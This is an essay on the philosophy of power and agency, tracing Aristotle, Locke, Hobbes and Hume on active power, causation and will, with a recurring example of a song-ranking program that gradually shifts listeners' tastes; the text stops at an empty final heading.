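# Whether exercising power requires agency

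## Power, efficient cause and agent: the terms and the question

In philosophy, a power is a capacity to bring about a change or to undergo one. Fire can heat water, water can be heated, and a physician can cure a patient. In ordinary speech, people also use the word more narrowly, for the position of those who can get what they want from others. Philosophers have long disagreed about which things have power at all. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes ascribed it to any moving body that produces a change in another. In the eighteenth, David Hume denied that we ever observe power, in matter or in our own minds, and Thomas Reid later allowed active power only to beings with a will. The dispute continues in metaphysics today, and a version of it also appears in political theory and the study of computer programs that affect what people do.

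Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions that are worded the same way. The first is whether things without minds produce changes or only transmit changes that began elsewhere. The second is whether we can conceive of power except on the model of our own actions. This question is about human thought, so even a firm answer would not settle what fires and rivers actually do. The third is whether something without aims can have or gain power over people. A philosopher can consistently hold that fire really does heat water, that human beings learned what producing a change is from their own exertions, and that only a being with aims can have power over anyone.

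Three cases help to keep the questions apart. In the simplest, a fire heats a pot of water. In the second, a physician who knows what keeps a body well can use that knowledge to heal or harm a patient. In the third, a program ranks songs for a music service's customers. It predicts from past plays which songs each listener is likely to choose and puts those at the top of the list. People mostly play songs near the top, and the service then retrains the program on these plays, so the next ranking reflects choices that the previous one helped to shape. After many rounds, the customers may be listening to a different kind of music, although nobody at the company aimed at that. Like the fire, the program has no obvious mind, but it changes people's conduct, so philosophers who agree about the fire can disagree about the program.

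### Aristotle on causes and powers

The vocabulary of the debate goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished four ways of explaining why something is as it is in *Physics*. One can explain a bronze statue by its bronze, its shape, its purpose, or the source from which its making started. Later writers call this source the efficient cause, meaning whatever produces a change. Aristotle's examples include a man who gives advice and the father of a child, but the definition doesn't require a mind. The notion even includes absences. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) points out that Aristotle treats the absence of a captain who would have steered a ship to safety as the cause of the shipwreck.

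Power is the capacity that enables such a cause to act. Aristotle's *Metaphysics Book 9 (Θ)* defines it in its primary sense as a source of change in another thing, or in the same thing considered as other. The last phrase covers physicians who treat themselves. Aristotle's *Metaphysics* explains elsewhere that the art of healing may be in the man who recovers, but not in his role as patient. Every power to act has a corresponding power to be acted on, which lies in the thing that changes. Oily things can burn, for example, and things that yield in a certain way can be crushed. Philosophers came to call the two kinds active and passive power. Aristotle's examples of active power include both heat, which is present in whatever can warm things, and the art of building, which is present in the builder, so the definition so far applies equally to fire and the craftsman.

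They separate in the book's second chapter, where Aristotle divides powers into rational and non-rational ones. A non-rational power has one effect, so what is hot can only heat. A rational power such as medicine can produce either health or disease because, he says, medicine is a kind of knowledge. To know a thing is to have an account of it, and the account of health also shows, though less directly, what the lack of health is.

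In the fifth chapter, Aristotle explains when each kind of power operates. When fire and water come together in the right way, the fire must heat and the water must grow hot. Medicine cannot work like that, because it is a power for opposite results, and if it operated automatically it would have to produce both at once, which is impossible. Aristotle says that desire or choice must decide between them. Once the physician decisively wants to heal and a patient in a suitable condition is present, she must act, just as the fire must heat. The difference is that her power needs a desire to direct it. By this test the song program belongs with the fire, since its ranking follows from the songs and the record of plays without any desire to settle it.

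Aristotle also argued that a power can exist while nothing is exercising it. The Megarians, a rival school, held that a thing can act only when it is acting. Aristotle replied that, if so, a builder loses his skill whenever he puts down his tools and regains it when he picks them up, people go blind many times a day, and anyone who is sitting can never stand up. Hobbes and Hume later rejected the distinction between having a power and exercising it, for different reasons.

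Scholars disagree about what the physician's power is a power to do. On the usual reading, which Charlotte Witt, Stephen Makin and Jonathan Beere share, medicine is a single power with two opposite results, healing and harming. *Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* argues instead that exercising medicine is an act of knowing. If health is a due balance of hot and wet elements in the body, then disease is a lack of that balance, and whoever understands one understands the other. This follows from how health and disease are related, not from any special feature of human agents. But Aristotle observes in *On the Soul* that people who have medical knowledge do not always heal, because something other than knowledge controls whether they act on it. When the physician treats someone, two sources of change work together: an account of health, from which she reasons out how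 to restore it, and a desire that moves her to act.

The parallel with heat supports the usual reading, since heating is clearly a change in something else and one expects the example of medicine to match it. The newer reading makes better sense of the argument that follows, which is about what knowledge reveals. On both readings, the physician's power affects the patient only in combination with her wants. Some present-day philosophers trace the idea of a two-way power, one that its holder can exercise or refrain from exercising in the same circumstances, to these chapters, though Aristotle's own pair of opposites is healing and harming. Grgić (2020), in *Aristotle’s Rational Powers and the Explanation of Action*, argues that the account explains the arts, including the teaching of them, but cannot serve as a model for rational action in general, since acts of courage or justice do not follow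 the same pattern.

### Locke on beginning motion and passing it on

John Locke adopted the distinction between active and passive power in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), but he used "active power" in a stricter sense than a capacity to produce change. In this stricter sense, a substance has active power when it "puts it self into Action by its own Power" (quoted in Wood 2023, *Locke, Active Power, and a Puzzle about Ascription*). When something outside sets it going, it acts only through its capacity to receive an impression.

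In Locke's example, a billiard ball moves when the cue strikes it, but he calls this "bare passion", something the ball undergoes. If it then hits a second ball, it passes on the motion it received and loses as much as the second ball gains. Anyone watching sees motion pass from one thing to another but never sees it start. Our own case seems different, because we find by experience that we can move a limb that was at rest merely by willing it. Locke concludes that we get the idea of a beginning of motion only from reflection on ourselves.

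The ball may still be a cause. Wood stresses that for Locke a cause is anything that makes something else begin to be, and that we recognise causes by regular succession. For example, we call heat the cause of wax melting because a certain degree of heat constantly makes wax fluid. Such a cause may be active or passive. Wood's example of a passive cause is a leaf that the wind carries onto a pond, which disturbs the surface but contributes no motion of its own.

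Scholars dispute how much Locke meant to claim. R. M. Mattern and Antonia LoLordo take him to confine active power to minds. On LoLordo's reading, every exercise of active power is an act of will. Wood answers that Locke is explaining where the idea of active power comes from and leaves open which things have it. Locke writes that he will not inquire into the origin of power itself but into "how we come by the Idea of it", and he says only that it "may be worth consideration" whether matter wholly lacks active power. In a passage he later crossed out of a 1685 draft, he went further and called it a clear truth that no created thing, mind or body, has an active power to produce change.

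The example of the limb is also weaker evidence for the mind's activity than it looks. In a letter of 1701 Locke described a paralysed man who wills to move his hand as fully as he ever did, but the hand does not move. So we know only from experience that willing moves limbs, just as we do that heat melts wax. Wood calls the resulting problem the ascription puzzle. Locke has a test for whether something is a cause, but none for whether a given cause begins a change or merely passes one on. For all his theory can establish, the mind might only pass on changes it receives. Vere Chappell sees no difficulty, because he holds that if a substance does something, we can immediately infer that it has the power to do it. Wood replies that describing an event as something the substance does, rather than undergoes, already presupposes the missing test.

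Some passages favour the stronger reading. Locke calls the ability to bring ideas to mind at one's own choice an active power, and he says that bodies clearly operate by impulse. But he explicitly declines to inquire into the origin of power, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he had settled where it lies. It is safer to conclude that the billiard ball supports a claim about the source of an idea, and that Reid, who later denied active power to everything without a will, needed further arguments. On Locke's terms, the fire, the physician and the song program are all causes. The physician's decision to treat someone gives the clearest idea of a change beginning, while the program, which runs because somebody starts it, looks more like the ball.

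### Two senses of "agent"

The word "agent" is similarly ambiguous. When Aristotle writes of an agent and a patient coming together, he means whatever acts and whatever is acted on, so a fire under a pot is an agent. Some metaphysicians still use the word in this wide sense, for anything that produces a change in something else, with or without a mind. In the philosophy of action, an agent is a being that acts on aims and on a view of its situation, also called an intentional agent. It is best to keep the unqualified word for this second sense.

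The political philosopher Arash Abizadeh draws the same distinction in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025). He calls the causal power that any thing may have "entity power", and an intentional agent's capacity to obtain what it might want "agent power". In his example, a man takes out his wallet to give alms and so attracts a thief. The man helped to cause the robbery, since it would not have happened had he kept the wallet in his pocket, but he exercised no power to bring it about. If an undercover police officer made the same gesture to catch a known mugger, with the same result, he would exercise power over the thief, because the robbery is an outcome he favours.

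Because the fire has no aims, it can have entity power over the water but no agent power. The same is true of the song program if it has no aims. If we define power over people as agent power, such a program has none by definition, whatever happens to the listeners. Abizadeh openly stipulates his terms for a theory of social power, which leaves open whether something else about the program deserves the attention we give to power.

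Influence is a more neutral word for what the program has. It means the difference a thing makes to what happens, compared with what would have happened without it. If the listeners would have played other songs from an alphabetical list, the ranking has influenced them. An observer could measure that difference without deciding whether the program wants anything. The result would depend on which comparison the observer chose, since a list in random order might have led the listeners to different songs again.

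## Hobbes: power is the efficient cause, and every moving body can have it

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) held that only bodies exist and that every change in them is a motion, which excluded any kind of power that only minds could have. He explained his view most fully in *De Corpore* ("On Body"), published in Latin in 1655 and in English in 1656. Mary Whiton Calkins reprinted its chapters on cause and power in *The Metaphysical System of Hobbes* (1905). These chapters consist largely of definitions, and much of what Hobbes concludes about power depends on the first few.

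### Cause and power in *De Corpore*

Hobbes says that one body acts on another when it produces or destroys an "accident" in it, meaning a property such as heat, colour or motion. He calls the first body the agent and the second the patient, so a fire that warms a hand is an agent in the wide sense. In a row of bodies that push one another, each body in the middle is both a patient of the one behind it and an agent on the one in front.

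The fire warms the hand because it is hot, not just because it is a body, or else every body would warm everything it touched. The hand must also be in a condition to grow warm. Hobbes uses "entire cause" for all the properties that the effect requires in the agents and the patient. The efficient cause is the agents' portion of these properties, and the material cause is the patient's. If either portion is incomplete, the effect doesn't occur, so a flame hot enough to light a dry log may fail to light a wet one.

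Hobbes also holds that only a moving body in contact with another can set it moving, and that rest causes nothing. So Aristotle's absent captain could not be an efficient cause of the shipwreck, and Hobbes would have to look for the cause in the wind, the waves and the motion of the ship. Purposes count as causes only in things that have sense and will, and even there they are efficient causes. On this view, a physician's thought of her patient's recovery is a motion inside her that helps to move her hands.

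In the next chapter, Hobbes says that an agent has the power to produce an effect when it has all the properties that the effect requires of an agent. He has just defined the efficient cause as those same properties, so he concludes that the agent's power and the efficient cause are the same thing. We call it a cause when the effect has already happened and a power when the effect is still to come. Likewise, the patient's passive power is the material cause. The two powers together make up "plenary", or full, power, which is the same as the entire cause.

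Hobbes adds that active power consists in motion. If one body pushes a second and the second pushes a third, the second body's motion is both an effect of the first push and the second body's power to move the third. For Hobbes, Locke's billiard ball therefore has active power as fully as anything in nature does. He also denies that motion passes from one thing to another. When a hand moves a pen, he says, a new motion comes into being in the pen. But no created thing can start a change by itself, since something else must have moved it first. Only God, whom he calls the first power of all powers in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), has no earlier cause. In his view, then, things without minds produce changes, and human beings have no special ability to begin them.

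Scholars disagree about whether a power of this kind is anything more than a body's structure and motion. Robert Pasnau argues that it isn't. Hobbes says that a power is a collection of accidents, and in one passage he says that an accident is only a way of conceiving a body, which seems to leave nothing in the world but bodies in motion. Stewart Duncan, in *Hobbes on Powers, Accidents, and Motions*, points out that if accidents are ways of conceiving, then powers seem to exist in the mind of whoever conceives the body, and the fire's power to heat would be in us. Duncan doubts that Hobbes meant this, because Hobbes never says it directly. The claim that active power is the agent's own motion also suggests that the power to heat is in the fire.

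### Why an act that never happens was never possible

Hobbes treats power as the same thing as cause, so he holds that a full power must produce its effect at once. Any delay, he argues, would show that part of the cause was still missing. This brings him close to the Megarians, against whom Aristotle argued that a builder keeps his skill when he puts down his tools.

Hobbes makes some allowance for idle powers. An agent considered alone has power conditionally, that is, if something brings it together with a suitable patient. In this sense, a fire with no pot over it can heat water. But he adds that without this meeting neither agent nor patient has power, and that we cannot properly call their properties powers. Duncan takes the conditional sense seriously, because all the properties that make up the efficient cause can be present while the patient lacks something. He also observes that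 it adds a claim about what would happen in other circumstances to an account that otherwise deals only with properties things actually have. The builder with no tools in his hands thus keeps whatever in his body makes him a builder, but whether he keeps a power depends on which of Hobbes's two statements we follow.

Hobbes also concludes that every possible act happens at some time. He defines an impossible act as one for which there is never a full power. If an act never happens, something it required was always missing, so there was never a full power for it and it was impossible. On this view, a log that rots in a forest without ever catching fire could not have burned, however dry it once was. He says people call tomorrow's rain a matter of chance only because they do not yet see its causes, which already exist.

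Duncan suspects that this is largely a matter of words. Hobbes seems to have defined "impossible" to mean what other people mean by "never actual", and his conclusion follows from that definition. The criticism is fair in the case of the log. Most people who say the log could have burned mean that it would have burned if somebody had lit it, and Hobbes gives no reason to deny that. But he also holds that whatever happens had an entire cause, from which it had to follow. This is a claim about the world that does not depend on how "impossible" is defined, so it needs separate support. Hobbes tried to provide that support when he wrote about the will.

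### The power of a person

Power seems rather different in Hobbes's political works. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defines the power of a man as "his present means to obtain some future apparent good", a passage that Duncan quotes. He divides this power into natural and instrumental. Natural power is outstanding ability of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental power consists of things such as riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through these abilities or by luck and can use to gain more power.

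Hobbes had given a different account eleven years earlier in the *Elements of Law*. There he identifies a person's power with the faculties of body and mind and the riches, authority and friendships acquired by them. He then observes that one person's power hinders the effects of another's, and concludes that power is only the margin by which one person's exceeds another's. He adds that equal powers destroy each other when opposed.

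The definition in *Leviathan* differs from *De Corpore* on two points, one of which concerns unused means. Suppose a rich man could buy a house but never does. *Leviathan* implies that his money gives him the power to get one, while *De Corpore* implies that the purchase was impossible because it never took place. The two accounts are compatible if the money is only part of a cause. The man would have bought the house if he had wanted it and somebody had been willing to sell, and at least one of these conditions was never met. On this reading, a person's power is always conditional, and Hobbes has to give up his remark that we cannot properly call conditional power a power.

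*Leviathan*'s definition also refers to a good. Hobbes says that each person calls "good" whatever pleases him, and that nothing is good without qualification. So a thing that cannot be pleased has no apparent good to obtain. The fire has active power over the water, but it cannot have power as *Leviathan* defines it. Hobbes didn't mean the two definitions to cover the same things, since he defined the one in *Leviathan* as the power of a man. He thus anticipates Abizadeh's separation of entity power from agent power, though he doesn't give the two separate names.

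The idea of power as excess is easier to reconcile with *De Corpore*. When two equally strong wrestlers push against each other and neither moves, each has an active power in that book's terms, but neither has the full power to move the other, because the opposing push leaves the cause incomplete. Sandra Field's *Hobbes and the Question of Power* (2014) shows that even in the *Elements of Law* Hobbes normally uses "power" for the faculties, not for the excess. For example, he writes of rivals with equal power, who would have no power at all if the word meant the excess. Field concludes that comparison explains what people's powers achieve but is not part of what Hobbes means by "power".

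Field also argues that Hobbes's view of human power changed. In the early works, riches and friends matter only because they lead back to somebody's natural abilities. Riches bring honour, for instance, as signs of the power that acquired them. In *Leviathan*, a person's power is a capacity that depends on other people and may have little to do with the person's own faculties. Hobbes writes there that a reputation for power is itself power, because it attracts followers who need protection. This fits less well with *De Corpore*, where an agent's power is a set of properties in the agent. A feared man's reputation consists of other people's opinions, so most of the properties that produce the effect are in those people. Hobbes could reply that his definition allows the efficient cause to be spread over many agents, but then the power is not strictly the feared man's own.

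### The will as one more cause

Hobbes applies this account to the human will too, even though people seem to choose whether to use their powers. In his view, an appetite is a small inner motion towards something that experience has shown to be pleasant, and an aversion is a motion away from something unpleasant. When we deliberate, appetite and aversion alternate as we picture the good and bad results of an action. The will is the last appetite or aversion before we act, or before acting becomes impossible. Animals also deliberate, so they have wills too, and humans are no freer than they are to will or not to will. An appetite has an entire cause, and it must follow once that cause is present.

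Hobbes applied this to liberty in a dispute with John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry. At the marquess of Newcastle's request, he answered a paper by Bramhall in a letter called *Of Liberty and Necessity*, which William Molesworth reprinted in volume 4 of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*. According to a note in the edition of Bramhall's *The Works of the Most Reverend Father in God*, the letter was printed in 1654 without Hobbes's knowledge. Bramhall then published the reply he had written in 1646.

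Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of obstacles to action, other than those in the agent's own nature. Water is free to run down the channel of a river but not across it, because the banks are in the way. It also cannot run uphill, but we say it lacks the power to do so rather than the liberty, since the obstacle is in the water itself. Likewise, a man in bonds lacks the liberty to walk, while a lame man lacks the power. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes uses the same example to show that liberty and necessity are compatible, because water runs down the channel both freely and necessarily. Unlike water, a person has a will, and Hobbes calls someone a free agent if he can act when he wills to act and refrain when he wills to refrain.

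Bramhall thought Hobbes's view left people with no real power over their own acts. As Hobbes reports the argument, Bramhall cited the apostle Peter's question to Ananias, who had sold some property: "After it was sold, was it not in thine own power?" He also cited Solomon, who asked God for wisdom when he might have asked for riches. Both stories seem to assume that a person could have acted differently. Bramhall conceded that causes determine what bees, spiders, young children and madmen do, but denied that causes determine true choices.

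Hobbes replies that he accepts "I can do if I will" but considers "I can will if I will" an absurd speech. He says the stories show that Ananias and Solomon chose, but not that their choices were uncaused. Something can be in a man's power because he would do it if he willed, even though outside causes determine what he wills. Hobbes also rejects the distinction between human choice and animal impulse. A horse shies from a strange figure and then goes forward to avoid the spur, and a person who hesitates between a hope and a fear does much the same.

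Hobbes also attacks the usual definition of a free agent as one that can refrain from producing an effect even when everything needed to produce it is present. This is close to what later philosophers call a two-way power. He calls the definition nonsense. A sufficient cause lacks nothing the effect needs, so if the effect could still fail to happen, something needed must have been missing. A sufficient cause is therefore also a necessary one. His example is a throw of two aces with a pair of dice. He argues that the position of the hand, the force of the throw and the shape of the table together included everything needed for that result, so the dice could not have fallen any other way.

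This argument does not refute Bramhall, because it assumes that whenever an effect might not have happened, something it needed must have been missing beforehand. Believers in two-way powers deny this. They hold that a person may have everything she needs in order to speak and still be able to stay silent, and that only her speaking settles which she does. Hobbes might answer that the effect also needs her decision. But the definition would still hold if "everything needed" excluded the decision, and the dispute would then be about whether the decision must have a sufficient cause too.

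Hobbes also argues that nothing can begin without a cause, because there would be no more reason for it to begin at one time than at another, so it would have to begin at all times, which is impossible. He uses similar reasoning in *De Corpore* to argue that a body at rest stays at rest until something moves it. But if there is no reason for a thing to begin now instead of later, it follows only that nothing explains the timing, not that the thing begins at every moment.

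Hobbes's mockery of "I can will if I will" is more successful, but only against people who think we control each act of will by a further act of will, which would need another to control it, and so on without end. A defender of Bramhall can reply that the ability to choose either way belongs to the person directly. The present-day philosopher Thomas Pink reads Hobbes as leaving ordinary causation as the only power, so that freedom is no longer a distinct power over alternatives. On this reading, what Bramhall called power over one's acts is just the part of causation that passes through a person's appetites. Reid later rejected this view of liberty. Hobbes shows that much of our ordinary talk about what people can do makes sense without a two-way power, but he doesn't show that such a power is impossible.

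### The commonwealth as an artificial man

However, Hobbes did ascribe power, and even a kind of will, to the state, which has no natural mind. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, he asks why we should not say that a watch has an artificial life, since life is only a motion of limbs. He then describes the state, or commonwealth, as an artificial man, with sovereignty as its soul, officials as its joints, and reward and punishment as its nerves.

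According to Field, Hobbes's earlier works distinguish people who cooperate for a shared end while each keeps a separate will from people who covenant to obey a single will. Only the second arrangement makes a commonwealth. Its members cannot hand over their strength or knowledge, so they transfer obedience instead, and the commonwealth's power is the combined power of its citizens. Hobbes says that because the commonwealth is a fictitious body, its faculties and will are fictitious too.

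So a thing can have great power without having a mind of its own. But the example does not show that power over people can exist without any minds, because every step in the exercise of the state's power depends on somebody's will. The sovereign who gives commands is a person or an assembly of people, and soldiers and judges carry out the commands because they hope for rewards or fear punishment.

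The covenant alone doesn't guarantee that power either. Field finds that Hobbes's early works conflate the sovereign's authority (*potestas*) with the actual capacity to bring things about (*potentia*), and that the later works separate them. A king whose subjects stop obeying him may keep all his authority, but he has little capacity left. In the later works Hobbes also recognises that people's powers constantly combine without any covenant. He had earlier treated loose associations as too short-lived to matter in politics. A faction that forms around a feared man can therefore have real power before anyone has given it a common will, fictitious or otherwise.

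### The fire, the physician and the song program

By the definitions in *De Corpore*, the fire has active power, and it exercises this power as soon as a suitable pot of water is in place. Hobbes reaches this result without treating the fire as a being that feels or strives as we do. In fact, he warns in a later chapter that we cannot infer that a fire is hot from the fact that it heats us, just as we cannot infer that it is in pain from the fact that it hurts us. This warning doesn't quite fit his earlier statement that fire warms because it is hot.

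The physician's power is of the same general kind as the fire's. Hobbes agrees with Aristotle that she needs a desire to direct it, but for him this desire is another motion in the entire cause, produced by earlier motions. If she heals a patient, then harming him on that occasion was never possible. Unlike the fire, she also has power in the sense of *Leviathan*, because her skill and reputation help her get what she wants.

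The song program runs on a machine that changes what appears on a screen and what comes out of a loudspeaker, so it works through moving bodies. Hobbes holds that outside objects cause our conceptions, which cause appetites, which lead to actions. The machine can therefore act on listeners in the full sense of *De Corpore*, even by changing what they want to hear. It would have power as *Leviathan* defines it only if something could appear good to it. Hobbes couldn't rule this out just because the machine is made of matter, since he thinks human appetites are motions of matter too. But he explains pleasure as a motion that helps the circulation of the blood, and appetite as a movement towards what experience has shown to be pleasant. Predicting which songs people will play involves neither, so the apparent goods in this case are what appears good to the listeners and the company.

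## Hume: neither matter nor mind shows us any power

Hobbes defined power and then said which things have it, but David Hume (1711–1776) thought philosophers should first ask what idea the word stands for. He took up the question in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and again in section VII of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which has the same title. He says that "power", "force", "energy", "agency" and "necessary connection" are nearly synonyms, so defining one by another teaches us nothing. He wanted to find the experience that gives us the idea behind all these words.

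### The copy rule and the search among bodies

Hume divides the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations and feelings, such as the taste of salt or a fit of anger. Ideas are the fainter copies we use when we remember or think. We can combine simple ideas into complex ones that match nothing we have experienced, but Hume holds that every simple idea comes from a simple impression that it exactly resembles. His evidence is that he always finds the two in matching pairs. He uses this rule to test disputed words. Anyone who uses such a word should be able to identify the impression its idea comes from, and if there is none, the word expresses no idea.

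Locke had suggested that we see new things happening in matter and infer that something must have the power to produce them. Hume replies that reasoning cannot supply a new simple idea. Hobbes had also tried to prove by reason alone that whatever begins must have a cause. Hume denies that this can be done, though he does not doubt the principle itself. Peter Millican, in *Notes on Hume on Causation*, quotes a letter in which Hume says he never asserted anything so absurd as that a thing might arise without a cause.

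When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the blow and then the second ball moving, but we see nothing that connects the two events. If we could perceive a power in the first ball, Hume argues, we could foresee the result before we had ever watched a collision. We also know that heat always accompanies flame, but we cannot learn why by looking at the flame. In the *Treatise* he challenges anyone who disagrees to name one cause in which we perceive the power that produces the effect.

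### Willing a limb to move

Locke had said that we find a change beginning when we move our own limbs. Hume agrees that our limbs move when we will them to, and that we are conscious of this at every moment. But he gives three arguments that we know it only from experience and never perceive how the willing produces the movement.

One of Hume's arguments concerns the union of mind and body. If we were conscious of a power in the will, he argues, we would know how the will is connected with its effects. We would then have to know what it is about minds and bodies that lets a thought move a piece of matter, and nobody knows this. Hume remarks that a secret wish that could move mountains or steer the planets would be no harder to understand.

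Hume also asks why the will can move the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. We have learned from experience that it can't, but we can give no reason. If we were conscious of a power over our fingers and of none over our heart, we would see why the will's influence stops where it does. Hume adds the case of a man who has just lost the use of an arm and still tries to move it. Locke had used paralysis to show that only experience tells us that willing moves limbs, but Hume draws the stronger conclusion that even a healthy person is not conscious of a power to move them. The paralysed man is conscious of exactly what a healthy person is conscious of. He has no power over the arm, and Hume holds that consciousness never deceives, so what they are both conscious of cannot be a power.

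The last argument comes from anatomy. When we will an arm to rise, the will acts first on nerves, muscles and "animal spirits", a fine fluid that physiologists of the time thought ran through the nerves. The arm rises only at the end of this chain. A power is a power to produce some effect, so we cannot know the power without knowing the effect. But we do not know what our willing immediately produces, so we cannot be conscious of the power that produces it.

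In all three arguments, Hume assumes that anyone who felt a power would understand how it works. This is a strong assumption, since we can feel a pain without knowing anything about nerves. Hume makes it because by a power he means whatever makes the effect certain to follow, so a person who perceived one should be able to predict the effect without having seen it before. His best evidence is the paralysed man, because what the man feels does not tell him whether his arm will move. But the case does not rule out that a healthy person feels more than he does. Perhaps she feels herself moving her arm as well as trying to move it.

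Hume makes parallel arguments about our command over our own ideas. To know a power to call up an idea, we would have to know what in the mind enables it to do so, but we notice only that the idea appears after we will it. Producing an idea also looks like creating something from nothing, which seems to require an infinite being. Our command has limits that we discover only by experience. We control our ideas better than our passions, and even our ideas only within narrow bounds. Finally, our self-command is greater in health than in sickness, in the morning than in the evening, and before a full meal than after one. Hume suspects that it depends on some hidden mechanism in the mind, the body or both.

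Another possible source of our idea of power is the effort we feel when we push against something heavy. In a note, Hume answers that we ascribe power where nobody supposes any effort, for example to God, who meets no resistance, and to lifeless matter, which feels nothing. We also cannot know in advance from the feeling what will follow it. But he concedes that the feeling helps to form the ordinary, inaccurate idea of power, and that people tend to imagine similar feelings in lifeless things that push each other.

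### Malebranche and the power of God

Some of these arguments predate Hume. In the *Treatise* he cites the French priest Nicolas Malebranche (1638–1715), who had argued in *The Search for Truth* that no created thing has any power. On this view, called occasionalism, God alone produces changes, and what we call causes are only the occasions on which he acts. The doctrine is older than Malebranche. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazālī, who denied any necessary connection between what people habitually take to be a cause and its effect.

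Malebranche counts something as a true cause only if the mind perceives a necessary connection between it and its effect. We can conceive, without contradiction, that we will an arm to move and it stays still, so our will is not a true cause. But it is a contradiction for God to will something and for it not to happen. Malebranche also argues from our ignorance of how we move our bodies. A man who cannot turn a tower upside down at least knows what he would have to do, but nobody knows how to direct the animal spirits to move a finger. People who have never heard of nerves move their arms better than the best anatomists do, so he concludes that God must be moving their arms.

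Malebranche imagines God deciding to do the opposite of whatever demons will, so that a body moves right whenever they will it to move left. The demons' willing would still determine which way the body went, but nobody would say that God had shared his power with them. Malebranche thinks human beings are in the same position, except that God usually does what they will.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche* describes another of Malebranche's arguments, from a later work. God keeps bodies in existence by continuously creating them, and he must create each one in a particular place. A body moves when God creates it in a different place from moment to moment, which leaves nothing for other bodies or minds to do. Malebranche's contemporary Fontenelle objected that colliding bodies must change their motion, so they pass Malebranche's test for a true cause. Malebranche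 answered that the laws of collision come from God's will, not from the nature of bodies. Leibniz complained that the theory makes every event a miracle, even if God acts by general laws, because created things contribute nothing.

Walter Ott, in *Causation, Intentionality, and the Case for Occasionalism*, explains the requirement of a logical connection between cause and effect by contrasting volitions with everything else. A volition is about its effect, as willing a door to open is about the door's opening, while a moving ball is not about anything. On Ott's reading, Malebranche thought that only a volition could be a cause. Occasionalism then depends on the assumption that only a mind can produce a change.

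Hume accepts Malebranche's case against power in creatures and extends it to God. Our idea of God, he says, comes from reflection on our own minds, and we have found no impression of power there. If our ignorance of how bodies act is a reason to deny them power, our ignorance of how God acts is just as good a reason to deny him power. Hume calls that conclusion absurd and impious, and advises Malebranche's side to admit that they have no adequate idea of power in anything. In a footnote he describes an omnipotent mind as one whose will every creature constantly obeys. This undercuts Malebranche's contrast between God and creatures. Whatever an omnipotent being wills must happen, but that follows from the meaning of "omnipotent" and does not explain how willing produces anything. In the *Enquiry* Hume asks whether it is harder to conceive that motion arises from a blow than from a volition.

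### The two definitions of cause

So far the word "power" seems to mean nothing. Hume avoids this conclusion by turning from single cases to repeated ones. One collision gives us no idea of power, but after many, we see the first ball strike and expect the second to move. Repetition has changed our minds, which now pass by habit from one event to the other. It has not changed the balls, since collisions a year apart do not affect each other. Hume says that this felt transition in the mind is the impression behind the idea of power. We then imagine that what we feel belongs to the balls. In the *Treatise* he concludes that power and necessity exist in the mind, not in objects.

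Hume expects readers to object that causes would still operate if nobody thought about them. He agrees that events would still follow one another in the same regular way. But he thinks anyone who ascribes a further tie to the objects is ascribing something only a mind can have.

Hume then defines "cause" in two ways, which we can call the regularity definition and the habit definition. In both, a cause is an object that comes before another and next to it. The regularity definition adds that all objects like the first stand in the same relation to objects like the second. The habit definition adds instead that the first object leads the mind to form the idea of the second. In the *Enquiry* he drops "next to it" and restates the regularity definition as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". This is a different claim, because a falling barometer may regularly precede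 storms even though the storms would come without it. Influence, in the sense of the difference a thing makes, fits this restatement.

The two definitions do not pick out the same things. A regularity that nobody has noticed satisfies only the regularity definition, while a habit based on a few misleading cases satisfies only the habit definition. Millican shows that Hume identifies causes by regularity, and that his rules for judging causes and effects never mention the habit definition. Helen Beebee (2007), in *The Two Definitions and the Doctrine of Necessity*, thinks that Hume is describing two ways we come to make causal judgements. We may find ourselves expecting one event when we see another, or we may compare the two deliberately, as a scientist does after a single controlled experiment.

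Hume draws several corollaries. All causes are efficient causes, so he rejects Aristotle's other three kinds. He also rejects Malebranche's distinction between causes and occasions. If motion always follows the blow, the blow is a real cause, and otherwise it is not a cause. There is only one kind of necessity, and it applies to human choices as well as to colliding balls. Finally, Hume says the distinction between a power and its exercise has no foundation.

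Hume gives no separate argument for this last corollary, but one is easy to supply. Suppose that a fire's power to heat water is only the fact that the water gets hot whenever there is such a fire. If no pot hangs over the fire, no water gets hot, and the fire contains nothing else that could count as an unexercised power. Hume therefore sides with the Megarians and Hobbes. But the regularity definition leaves room for something like Hobbes's conditional power, since the water has grown hot whenever people have put pots over fires like this one.

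### How far the copy rule holds

Hume's argument depends on the copy rule, which is only a generalisation from the perceptions he examined. If someone claims to have a simple idea of power without a matching impression, Hume cannot refute her by citing the rule, because her idea would be a counterexample to it. He even admits one exception, that a man who had seen every shade of blue but one could form an idea of the missing shade. This does not help his opponents much, since the missing shade resembles others the man has seen. Reid, who thought it obvious that we have an idea of power, later rejected the rule.

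Hume's treatment of the idea of power as simple is also doubtful, because he says that a power is always relative to an effect, and ideas of relations seem to have parts. Millican suggests that Hume was looking for one simple element, the notion of one thing following from another instead of merely coming after it. We could get this notion by noticing ourselves draw an inference, and we could sensibly apply it to billiard balls. However, Millican grants that Hume repeatedly describes the impression as something we feel, and we can't sensibly ascribe a feeling to a ball.

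In the *Treatise* Hume calls this impression a "determination" of the mind to pass from one idea to another. But if we could feel one thought determining the next, we would be feeling a power at work in our own minds, which he has denied we can do. Hume replies that here too we find only that one perception regularly follows another. In the *Enquiry* he drops the causal word "determination" and speaks of a "customary transition". It is then less clear how a mere succession of thoughts could give us the idea that one thing must follow another.

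Hume's challenge to Locke is serious even without the copy rule. Anyone who claims to perceive power in the will but not in a fire must say what she perceives in the first case but not the second.

### Unused power over other people

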